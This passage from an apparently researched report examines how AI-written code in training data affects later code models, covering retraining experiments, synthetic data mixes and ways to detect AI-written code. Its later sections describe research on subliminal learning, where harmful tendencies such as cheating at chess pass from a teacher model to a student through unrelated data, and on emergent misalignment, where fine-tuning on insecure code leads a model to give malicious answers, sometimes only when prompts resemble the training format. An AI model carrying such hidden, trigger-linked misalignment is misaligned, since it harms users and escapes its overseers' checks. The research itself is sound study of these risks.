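The experiment also started from AI-written code. StarCoder2 had written the 50,000 samples, and its developers had kept only programs that passed an execution check. The results suggest that code gets stranger when models repeatedly copy it without a filter, but the experiment did not compare human-written with AI-written training data.

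### Correct but repetitive logical expressions

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) measured correctness and variety separately in an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*. They used logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can check with certainty. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 different expressions that all evaluated to True, then had it write 10,000 more. They repeated this for 50 generations, with a new model each time, and counted an expression as correct if it evaluated to True.

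The number of correct expressions dropped by around 20 per cent in the first generation. When each new set replaced the old one, the number then rose until every expression was correct in generation 6. But the models also wrote fewer different expressions: about 400 by generation 15, fewer than ten by generation 21 and one by generation 39.

Briesch and colleagues also measured variety by how many tokens they had to add, remove or replace to turn one expression into another. This measure fell steeply while the number of different expressions was still stable. Counting distinct programs in a code corpus could therefore miss the early stages of the same loss of variety.

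Correctness rose because the process strengthened whatever was already most common, which in the main experiment was the correct answer, and not because the models were getting better at logic. When Briesch and colleagues started with expressions that were all False, the output became entirely False. When they started with an equal mix, two of five runs drifted towards True, one drifted towards False and two stayed balanced over ten generations.

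This may explain why correctness rose here but fell in the code experiment. A model can repeat the same true expression and be correct every time, but a program has to solve a particular problem, so a model that keeps writing the same few programs will fail most of a benchmark.

Keeping old data slowed the loss of variety. Over 50 generations, variety fell by 30 per cent when each training set drew equally on the original data and every generated set. In another version, the dataset kept growing and a fixed share of each addition was fresh:

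| Fresh data in each addition | Loss of variety over 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | About 36% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 25% | About 11% |

Briesch and colleagues expected variety to reach zero eventually in every version. That seems unlikely when a tenth or a quarter of each addition is fresh, because the corpus would always contain many different expressions. Their sampling settings also favoured likely tokens, which by itself would reduce variety. The language had only eight tokens and most of the results come from single runs, so the percentages are a poor guide to real code.

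### One round with newer models

Training a code model on its own unchecked answers can improve it. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) had six models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, write one answer to each of about 10,000 contest problems. They removed only empty and one-line answers and trained each model on the rest of its own. All six scored higher on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent, and the other five gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

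Zhang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some, only one token is right, such as the value in a comparison, while at others several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature prevents errors at the first kind but discourages different approaches at the second. They generated most of the training answers with settings that cut off unlikely tokens, so the retrained models gave those tokens less probability. The models could then run at a higher temperature and try more approaches with fewer errors. Adjusting the temperature of the original 30-billion-parameter model without retraining never raised its score above 43.5 per cent.

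In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated the training answers at a temperature so high that about 62 per cent contained no recognisable code. Training on these answers still raised the model's score to 48.1 per cent, provided that unlikely tokens were excluded during testing. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from changing the model's token probabilities rather than from learning correct solutions.

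This also weakens the idea that repeated training on a small set of a model's own programs is always harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-30B-Instruct model for 2,500 steps with 32 answers per step, or about eight passes over the data. The outcome must depend on other choices, such as the model, the learning rate and the sampling settings.

After one round of retraining, the 30-billion-parameter model still used more than one approach. The share of problems it solved within five attempts rose from 53.5 to 71.6 per cent. But suppressing unlikely tokens can also make models lose rare patterns, and contest problems would probably not show whether a model had forgotten an obscure library.

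Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, got the opposite result when they trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers to 9,168 programming questions. Its scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench fell. When the model first checked its answers, the scores rose from 45.1 to 49.0 per cent on one version and from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent on the other. Models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved with the checks.

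The model did all the checking itself, in three stages, without running the programs. In the first stage, it inferred the question from an answer and compared the result with the real question. In the second, it looked for errors of fact or logic, and in the third it classified the answer as correct or incorrect. It repeated each stage five times, and an answer was discarded if it was rejected even once.

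A model's judgement of its own code can therefore be a useful filter, at least before retraining changes the model. The form of the check also seems to matter. In Lee and Liang's mathematics experiments, the average gain was 8.4 points with all three stages and 4.9 points with a simple question about correctness, which is closer to the good-or-bad score. They also used a separate set of problems to choose the best version of the model from different points in training, which reduces the risk from overtraining.

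Nobody has established why training on unfiltered answers helped in one study and hurt in the other. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues used newer Qwen3 models and chose different temperatures for writing the training answers and for the final test, and the combination strongly affected their results. Neither study ran a second round, so the gains might grow, stop or reverse with more rounds.

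### Distance from a yearly crawl of GitHub

Song and colleagues' experiment was harsher than ordinary pretraining. Each round used 5,000 programs, all from one model, while a crawl covers millions of repositories in which people probably still wrote most of the code. The experiment also discarded each round's programs and reused the same prompts, while a crawl keeps most old code and adds new tasks.

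Other features of the experiment could make it too mild a test. HumanEval+ consists of short, common exercises, so it would not show whether a model had lost the ability to use a rare idiom or an unusual library. The generated programs were also short, while agents now change whole projects and may introduce problems that are not visible in any single function. Five rounds would correspond to five yearly crawls, but developers can release models more than once a year.

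None of these experiments pretrained a code model from scratch or mixed human-written and AI-written repository code in realistic proportions. No published experiment appears to have done both to measure the effect of incidental AI-written code, even with small models. The code experiments with repeated rounds of training used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger models in the Apple study trained for only one round.

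A more direct test would be to pretrain several models on equal amounts of code, with AI-written files making up none, a tenth or a third of the total. The human-written and AI-written files would need to come from similar projects and dates, so that newer libraries or easier tasks did not distort the comparison. Training on each mix several times would show how much the results vary by chance, and tests on rarely used libraries would show losses that HumanEval+ misses. The hardest part would be finding recent files known to have been written without AI.

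## Models trained on machine-written code on purpose

Many model developers add machine-written code to their training data on purpose, and in most published comparisons their models improve. This is the main evidence against the idea that AI-written code necessarily makes later models worse. It is weaker evidence about code that a crawl picks up by accident, because developers do not choose or check that code in the same way.

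Microsoft's phi-1 made the approach popular in 2023. Microsoft trained the model, which had only 1.3 billion parameters, on filtered web code plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved about half of the HumanEval problems, more than many larger models could at the time.

### Synthetic code in recent training mixes

The synthetic share now ranges from a small part of a model's code data to most of it. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model with a pool of 598 billion tokens of code. About 171 billion of those tokens, or 29 per cent, are questions and answers that a language model wrote about short pieces of code. Code makes up half of the training mix in *dQwen3.5* (2026), and 84 per cent of that code comes from synthetic collections. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* gives more weight to the original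 repository code, with three passes over it and two over the synthetic material derived from it.

Experiments that change only the training data are better evidence that synthetic code helps than a finished model's high score, which could have other causes. Tu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model for another 10 billion tokens on different data mixes. Selecting repository files with clear algorithms, instead of using general repository code, raised pass@1 by 7.80 points on EvalPlus, which adds more tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Replacing half of the selected files with synthetic exercises raised it by another 8.42 points. Both gains were larger with 100 billion tokens. Selecting better repository files therefore helped almost as much as adding synthetic exercises, so a study that compared synthetic exercises with unselected code would make the exercises look about twice as useful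 as they are.

Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, tested what happens when rewritten code replaces the original completely. A language model rewrote repository files to follow official style guides and added tests and documentation. Gupta and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model for another 100 billion tokens on one of three mixes:

| Training code | HumanEval | MBPP |
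|---|---|---|
| Original files only | 28.7% | 58.7% |
| Rewritten files only | 40.9% | 5.6% |
| Half of each | 30.5% | 60.3% |

The model's MBPP score probably fell because it could no longer handle the benchmark's varied wording and names, which is roughly how Gupta and colleagues explain the drop. A general loss of programming ability is less likely, since the model solved more HumanEval problems. Keeping half of the original files prevented the drop on MBPP but also removed most of the gain on HumanEval, where the mixed model solved only three more problems than the model trained on originals.

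The best synthetic share also depends on the stage of training. Qin and colleagues added question-and-answer data after six trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. In the first stage, code scores improved until this data made up 30 per cent of the mix, and fell at higher shares. In a later stage, starting from a model already trained on such data, the average code score rose from 47.2 with a 30 per cent share to 52.4 with 70 per cent. But about 80 per cent of the questions were about science, and only about 26 billion tokens were about code. They suspect that the earlier decline came from too little variety in the code questions, so their percentages don't show how much synthetic code can be added before a model gets worse.

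For web text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared ten shares of synthetic data, from zero to 100 per cent. Rephrased text worked best at about 30 per cent. The best share of question-and-answer text was about 50 per cent in the smaller experiments and closer to 30 per cent in the larger ones. The three mixes in *CodeAlchemy* are the nearest equivalent for code, but they are too few to find the best share. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that synthetic code complements raw code particularly well in smaller models, which is another reason not to apply one ratio to every model.

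### Records of agents at work

Developers also train on traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) used traces in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Traces made up 10 per cent of the midtraining mix. Most of the rest came from pull requests, whole repositories and some repeated pretraining data.

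To measure the effect of the traces, they trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models for 100 billion tokens, with and without the traces, and then fine-tuned every version the same way. The table gives pass@1 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench; a version of SWE-bench with more programming languages; and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line.

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
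|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With traces | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Each result comes from a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Training on the traces still gave better results on all three benchmarks. The researchers had reserved their best traces for fine-tuning, so the midtraining set included weaker ones, some from older models. Weaker machine output can therefore be useful, at least after filters have removed unfinished sessions, repetitive loops and leaked solutions.

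Which parts of a trace the model was trained to predict mattered more than any of these differences. In a separate test with an earlier fine-tuning recipe, the model scored 37.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified when trained to predict only the agent's actions, and 27.5 per cent when also trained to predict tool output.

This is not a comparison of AI-written with human-written code, because traces teach a model how to use tools, which the three benchmarks require and ordinary files do not demonstrate. The "natural" part of the mix also includes 12.1 million merged pull requests from public GitHub repositories. If some are recent, agents probably wrote part of that data too.

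### Why synthetic code can help

In many of these recipes, a stronger model writes training data for a weaker one. For *CodeAlchemy*, a model with about 20 billion parameters did most of the writing, and a model with three billion learned from it. The smaller model can imitate solutions that it could not have found alone. Using a stronger model is the clearest difference from the experiments in which small models got worse after repeated training on their own programs.

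Developers use real code to vary the output. A model asked thousands of times for a programming exercise tends to repeat itself, so they put a different source file in each prompt to give it a new subject. Tu and colleagues have a model turn each selected file into a task, an analysis, a solution and tests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes rewriting Nvidia's whole collection of Python files, and translating Python into C++ to improve the model's C++.

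Variety that comes from a list of topics has a clear limit. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval and asked a model for up to five problems on each set of one to four concepts. The number of possible sets is:

91 + 4,095 + 121,485 + 2,672,670 = 2,798,341

Five problems for each set would make 13.99 million, which matches the reported total of about 14 million. All of them recombine concepts from the 164 problems in HumanEval. A model trained on them should therefore do well on HumanEval, but its score would be a poor measure of its skill at anything else.

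Developers then check the generated code. Nvidia tested its rewritten Python files for syntax errors and used Pylint, a program that looks for likely mistakes and poor style, to see whether the rewriting had improved them. Gupta and colleagues ran their generated problems and solutions, which eliminated about 28 per cent. They also removed duplicate source files before rewriting, so that a much-copied file would not produce many similar results. Most developers also keep repository code in the training data, which supplies uses and styles that the writing model might never produce.

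AI-written code in a crawl meets some of these conditions by chance:

| Condition | AI-written code in public repositories |
|---|---|
| A stronger model wrote it | Often true for a small new model, rarely for a new frontier model |
| Real code guided the writing | Often, because agents work inside existing projects |
| Somebody ran it | Sometimes, but a snapshot rarely records the result |
| Developers removed duplicates | Mostly for close copies, not for reworded ones |
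| Human-written code stays in the mix | Yes, but its share of new code is shrinking |
| Developers know and control the amount | No |

Repository code usually exists because somebody wanted the program, an advantage that the table leaves out. A synthetic exercise may be correct and still resemble nothing a programmer would need. But the condition about stronger writers seriously limits how far these results apply to the most capable models. A company training a new frontier model has few stronger writers to learn from, and most of the AI-written code in its crawl came from older and weaker models.

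### Errors and habits that survive the checks

Nvidia checked that the solutions to its 14 million problems were valid Python, but this check, like the compile check in the retraining experiments, cannot detect wrong answers. Running tests can, but only if the tests are right. When the same model writes the task, the solution and the tests, the same mistake can appear in all three. For example, a model may write a date function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and a test that wrongly counts 1900 as one. The function will then pass. Even correct tests can miss security flaws. A database query that pastes in a user's text without protection returns the right rows in an ordinary test and fails only when someone attacks it.

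Checks also change which kinds of program remain. To teach models what code does when it runs, Gupta and colleagues had a model turn four million files into programs that record their own execution, keeping only popular libraries. They ran each program three times and removed those with empty or inconsistent records, about three-quarters of the total. These restrictions suit that purpose, but they exclude programs that depend on unusual libraries, the network or the time of day. Developers who applied them to all their code would have a reliable corpus with large gaps. The corpus would also retain any habits of the writing model that don't stop a program from running, such as a preference for certain names or libraries.

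### Traits that pass through filtered output

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass traits to another through data that seems unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences, and the student also came to prefer owls. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments also picked up harmful tendencies from a badly behaved teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

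The original explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change d, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of training with a squared-error loss and a small learning rate η changes the student's parameters by:

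Δ = η × JᵀJd

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

d · Δ = η × |Jd|²

This is never negative, whatever the prompts are about, so training on numbers can push the student towards everything that made the teacher different, including its preference for owls. If the two models start from unrelated parameters, the student has a different J and the argument no longer holds.

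Skills can pass to a student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, excluding anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent at counting letters. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 per cent. In another experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess attempted to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent before training.

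The effect can depend on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. With one size of add-on, a student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9 per cent before training. The figure was 12.9 per cent without the opening instruction used in training. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after full training of a much smaller model, so it is not purely a product of LoRA.

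Whether traits can pass between unrelated models matters more for public code, because many companies' tools write it and a new model usually starts pretraining from fresh random parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations and found weak transfer. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

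| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lower rows contain far more such runs than chance would produce. They also most closely match the case of a company pretraining a new model on a crawl, although one teacher wrote all the fine-tuning data in these tests, and a crawl mixes the work of many models and people. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on output from a closely related one, as often happens with deliberate synthetic data. A filter for correct code probably wouldn't help, because the trait may not appear as an error in any single file.

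### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

Training on code with visible faults can also affect a model's behavior outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

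Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on secure answers to the same requests did not cause it, so the flaws in the code mattered, not just the use of machine-written code. In their tests, further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the malicious answers.

Those tests may have missed some misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In every mix with up to 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the instructions asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3 per cent with 20 per cent insecure code and 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent. The misaligned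 behaviour had become tied to prompts that looked like the training data. Some of it remained when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of the mix, and some also remained after a later round of training on 10,000 helpful conversations.

A crawl can easily contain more than 5 per cent flawed files. Schreiber and Tippe found recognised weaknesses in 12.1 per cent of files that credited an AI tool, so the share of bad code is not the main difference between these experiments and pretraining. The experiments present every flawed program as an assistant's reply to a user who asked for help, near the end of training, whereas a flawed file in a crawl has no user or assistant attached and is followed by long stages of training in helpful behaviour. Most of the flaws in crawled code are also accidents of a kind that people have always made. Mao and colleagues' matched comparison found high-risk security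 alerts about equally common in AI-written and human-written code, so replacing one with the other would hardly change how much insecure code a model is trained on.

Pretraining data may still influence how far bad behaviour spreads after fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which each task had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" answer. When they included more misaligned answers in pretraining, later fine-tuning on misaligned examples of a hard task had wider effects. The language has no harmful content, so the result suggests how bad behaviour could spread more than how dangerous real code is.

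### Coding agents' progress through 2026

While AI-written code spread through public repositories, the best agents improved rapidly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported a top score of 2.5 per cent when they introduced it in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Many of the projects involve design, video or other work besides programming, but such a rise would be hard to explain if models' coding skills had collapsed.

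The 38.8-point rise in the score could easily hide a smaller loss from AI-written training data. If that data lowered the score by six points, other improvements raised it by 44.8, and the published scores would be the same as if the data had no effect. Developers changed training methods, synthetic data and the software around their agents during that year, and they do not publish enough about their training data to separate the causes. Their newest models may also have trained mostly on code from before the large increase in agents' work. Like HumanEval, the index would probably not show a loss of rare idioms or unusual libraries.

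### The matched-corpus experiment

Nobody appears to have published this pretraining test, which could compare models trained on a single crawl with and without its AI-written files. Deleting those files would not be enough, because the remaining corpus would be smaller, older on average, and contain fewer of the tests and web applications that agents often write. Any of these differences could cause a lower score.

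A better design would replace each AI-written file with a human-written one in the same language and of similar length, date and topic. A third corpus could replace an equal number of human-written files with other human-written files matched in the same way, to measure how much the replacement process changes the result. A fourth could delete the AI-written files without replacing them, since a developer with a filter would be choosing between keeping and deleting those files.

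The basic experiment is affordable. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of code, which took 560 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. At that rate, training three models on each of the four corpora would take 6,720 hours and cost about $13,000 at two dollars an hour, not including the cost of labelling and matching the files.

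Detecting a small effect would be harder. If two models each solve about 30 per cent of n problems and attempt each problem once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly:

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

With HumanEval's 164 problems, the sampling error in the difference between two models' scores is about five points. Reducing it to one point would take 4,200 problems, or fewer if both models are tested on the same problems. Xing and colleagues used a finer measure, the model's prediction error on reference answers. In an experiment comparing models trained on different amounts of AI-written code, people would have to write those answers, because a model trained on more AI-written code would probably predict AI-written answers more accurately.

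Errors in identifying AI-written files would also shrink the measured effect. The detector in the earlier example catches 80 per cent of AI-written files and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. In a corpus where 14.3 per cent of files are AI-written, replacing every flagged file with an unflagged one would reduce that share to 3.6 per cent, so the two corpora would differ by only three-quarters of the intended amount. Commit records would give more reliable labels, but only for code written by agents.

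Experiments with small models could also give misleading results. Almost any AI tool in use since 2024 writes better code than a model with one billion parameters, so a small model might benefit from the AI-written files as it does from synthetic exercises. The same files could make a frontier model worse, because weaker models would have written them. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the benefit shrinks as the new model's coding ability approaches that of the models that wrote the files.

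## Tests of ways to identify and filter AI-written code

The marks that coding tools leave in a project's history are the most reliable evidence of AI authorship, but much AI-written code has no such marks. Programs that detect AI authorship from the code itself could in principle find the rest, but in the newest tests they make too many mistakes on unfamiliar code to clean a training corpus well. Keeping only code written before a cut-off date excludes nearly all AI-written code, but also excludes everything people have written since.

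Two measures describe how well a method works. Precision is the share of flagged items that AI really wrote, and recall is the share of AI-written items that the method flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some tests report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the AI and human classes.

### Commit trailers and bot accounts

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Searches for trailers and for agents' own accounts rarely flag the wrong commits. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports a manual check of 500 commits that such a search had attributed to Claude, Cursor or Copilot, and all 500 attributions were correct. The true error rate is therefore probably below 0.6 per cent. But Git, the software that records commits, does not verify trailers, so *Agents on the Patch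 Path* (2026) treats them as declarations and avoids the term "verified authorship".

Recall is much worse, and researchers can seldom measure it because they don't know which unmarked commits an agent made. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a rare exception, a computer-checked mathematical proof for which language models wrote all the code. Only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits, or 28.4 per cent, came from an agent's account or had an agent's trailer. Agents at first ran on the developers' own machines and committed under the developers' names, until the team set up bot accounts and trailers. One research project is a poor guide to GitHub as a whole, but recall was low here even though nobody seems to have been hiding the agents' work.

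Recall also depends on where researchers look. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* combined several kinds of search and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for the agent's own account found 3.3 per cent of them. Counting pull requests missed 79 per cent of the projects whose commits showed use of Claude Code, while counting commits missed nearly all users of Codex.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Microsoft's code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so unmarked code is not a reliable sample of human work. They also cite a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in the *AIDev* dataset, which found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0 per cent of them.

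### Recovering trailers for a snapshot

A snapshot corpus has no commit history, but The Stack v3 contains what a developer needs to find it. For each repository, Hugging Face stores the name, GitHub's numeric identifier and the exact commit that the crawler copied. A developer could use these to label the files in four steps:

1. Download the repository's history up to the stored commit.
2. Run Git's "blame" command, which lists the last commit to change each line of a file.
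3. Search those commits for trailers and agents' accounts.
4. Record the share of the file's lines that came from marked commits.

If 150 of the 200 lines in dates.py came from commits with a Claude trailer, the file would get a score of 75 per cent. Unlike a yes-or-no label, this score distinguishes mostly AI-written files from those in which an agent changed a few lines. The score would be wrong if a person later reindented the whole file, because "blame" would credit every line to that person. Some repositories will also have disappeared since the crawl, and others will have lost their trailers when maintainers combined commits.

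Copied files are another problem because deduplication keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, which may not be the original. The file's history there may be a single large commit by whoever imported it. The full corpus lists every repository that contains an identical file, so a developer could also check the file's history in the others.

Downloading the history of more than 170 million repositories would be a huge job. Searching the stored file paths requires no download and would find projects that have instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. These files show that a project was set up for an agent, but not which code the agent wrote. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 63.6 per cent of projects with Claude's configuration files also had signs of Claude in their commits. A developer could examine projects with these files first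 and skip the millions that have not changed since 2021.

### Authorship records and disclosure

A trailer covers a whole commit, but newer formats track authorship line by line. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for files that record which lines came from AI, which model wrote them and which conversation produced them. Cognition, the company behind Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the standard's supporters. In April 2026, when the standard was about three months old, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from development teams.

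Git AI, an open-source tool, already works in a similar way. Supported agents report the lines they write, and the tool stores the reports in Git notes, which are attachments to commits. This avoids guessing from style and can correctly represent a file with mixed authorship. However, an ordinary download of a repository leaves out Git notes, so a crawler would have to request them separately. Code that someone pastes from an unsupported chatbot would have no record. Nobody appears to have independently measured how complete or accurate either kind of record is, and neither can label code that agents wrote before it existed.

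Projects can also require contributors to disclose AI use. Horikawa and colleagues suggest automatically checking that each commit has the required trailer. This can confirm that a contributor made a statement, but not that it is true. In one case they describe, the maintainer of a media player rejected a pull request that added 8,770 lines in 95 files, judging it to be probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's signature, and the public evidence doesn't show who was right.

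### Codeberg's rule against "vibe-coded" projects

Members of Codeberg, a member-run non-profit code host, went further than disclosure in July 2026 and voted to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects in its terms of use. The term means software that people build mainly by prompting a model. The vote was 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, and about half of the active members took part.

Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) give the reasons in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, a post on Codeberg's blog. Many concern computing resources. AI companies' crawlers overload Codeberg's servers by requesting every page of every project's history. Some vibe-coded projects have one developer and almost no users, yet use as much storage and testing time as the largest community projects. Demand from AI has also raised hardware prices, and a type of drive that once cost Codeberg €700 now costs €3,700.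 Another reason is that people who generate single-use software from scratch have less incentive to share small tools and improve them together.

The rule has clear limits as a way to get cleaner training data. Codeberg's administrators have no better way than anyone else to prove that a model wrote a project, so the rule will be easiest to enforce when the developer admits it or the project's history makes it obvious. Contributors to an ordinary project can still use AI without saying so, and a banned project can move to another host, where crawlers will find it. The Stack v3 takes its code only from GitHub, so the rule would not have directly changed that corpus. Codeberg may in time become a relatively good source of human-written code, but its members are unlikely to welcome its use for model training. In the same vote, they approved a second motion that calls generative AI incompatible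 with responsible free-software development.

### Cut-off dates

The simplest filter keeps only code from before AI tools were common. GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, so a corpus that ends that year contains almost no AI-written code. Researchers also use date cutoffs to find human-written code for testing detectors. Wang and colleagues used code from 2008 to 2010, and Horikawa and colleagues used commits from before the Copilot preview as one of their comparison groups.

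A date cut-off removes more code than necessary when it is applied to a snapshot. If someone wrote a file in 2015 and changed one line in 2024, the snapshot has only the 2024 version, so a filter that uses the file's date would drop the whole file. Recovering the December 2021 version from the project's history would keep nearly all of it. The dates can also be wrong, and Hugging Face warns that its file timestamps are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata.

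The larger drawback of training a model only on code from before 2022 is that the training data would lack everything newer. It would include no examples of Mojo, a programming language that appeared in 2023. The model would also learn coding practices that no longer work. In April 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for data analysis, removed a common command for adding rows to a table. Old code is full of that command, so the model would probably keep writing it, and the programs would fail.

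A corpus that ended in 2021 would also lack many security fixes. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in much Java software. The library's maintainers released fixes that month, but many projects upgraded later, so the corpus would contain many files that request a vulnerable version and few that request a safe one. More generally, it would contain the faulty code for every flaw that people discovered after 2021 and none of the repairs.

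### Classifiers trained on style

A style classifier learns from labelled examples which names, comments, layouts and phrases are associated with AI-written code. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on more than a million code samples in seven programming languages. The samples covered general GitHub projects, programming contests and research, and the AI-written ones came from 43 models. The best classifier separated human from AI-written code with an F1 score above 0.99.

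Results like that depend on the test code resembling the training code. Scores fell sharply when a classifier met a new kind of program:

| Classifier | F1 on familiar code | F1 on unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| *Droid*, trained on general projects | 0.99 | 0.54 (contest code) |
| *Droid*, trained on contest code | 0.98 | 0.50 (general projects) |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 72-billion-parameter model | 0.996 | 0.789 |
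| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Subhiksha G and colleagues, CodeBERT | 0.994 | 0.353 |
| *AICD Bench*, average of many detectors | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The rows use slightly different versions of F1, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) and *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) describe entries in the same competition. Both teams trained on programming-contest solutions in C++, Java and Python, and the final test added other languages as well as research and production code. The three models that Berdichevsky and colleagues fine-tuned were almost equally good on familiar code, but the smallest did far worse than the other two in the final test.

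In the contest, the CodeBERT classifier built by Subhiksha G and colleagues found 88 per cent of the AI-written samples, but only 22 per cent of the samples it flagged were AI-written. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by the contest's organisers, and the baseline scores imply that about 22 per cent of its test samples were AI-written. If the contest had a similar mix, a program that flagged every sample would have had the same precision as the classifier.

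*AICD Bench* tests detectors on code from 77 models in nine programming languages. A new kind of program hurt the detectors more than a new language did. Their average macro-F1 was 0.63 when both were familiar, 0.42 when only the language was new, and 0.20 when only the kind of program was new. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test as a whole. The averages include some very weak detectors. Without special training, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to reason step by step, scored 0.62 on a sample of the test, which is still too low for a filter.

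Horikawa and colleagues ran the test closest to real repository conditions. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, removed the agents' signatures and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from those with no sign of AI. They tested the detectors on projects outside the training data. The best one had an AUC of 0.859, which means that a random agent commit scored higher than a random human one about 86 times in 100, compared with 50 in 100 by chance.

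Only 5.9 per cent of the commits came from agents. At the threshold the researchers chose, the detector found half of them, and its precision was 0.332, so about two in three of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Some of those flags may have been right, since the human group must include unmarked AI use.

Most of the signal was also outside the code. In a typical project, the median commit message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. The best AUC from the code changes alone was 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the code identified Claude Code's commits barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.533. A corpus such as The Stack v3 contains the code but not the commit messages, so its builders would have only the weaker signal.

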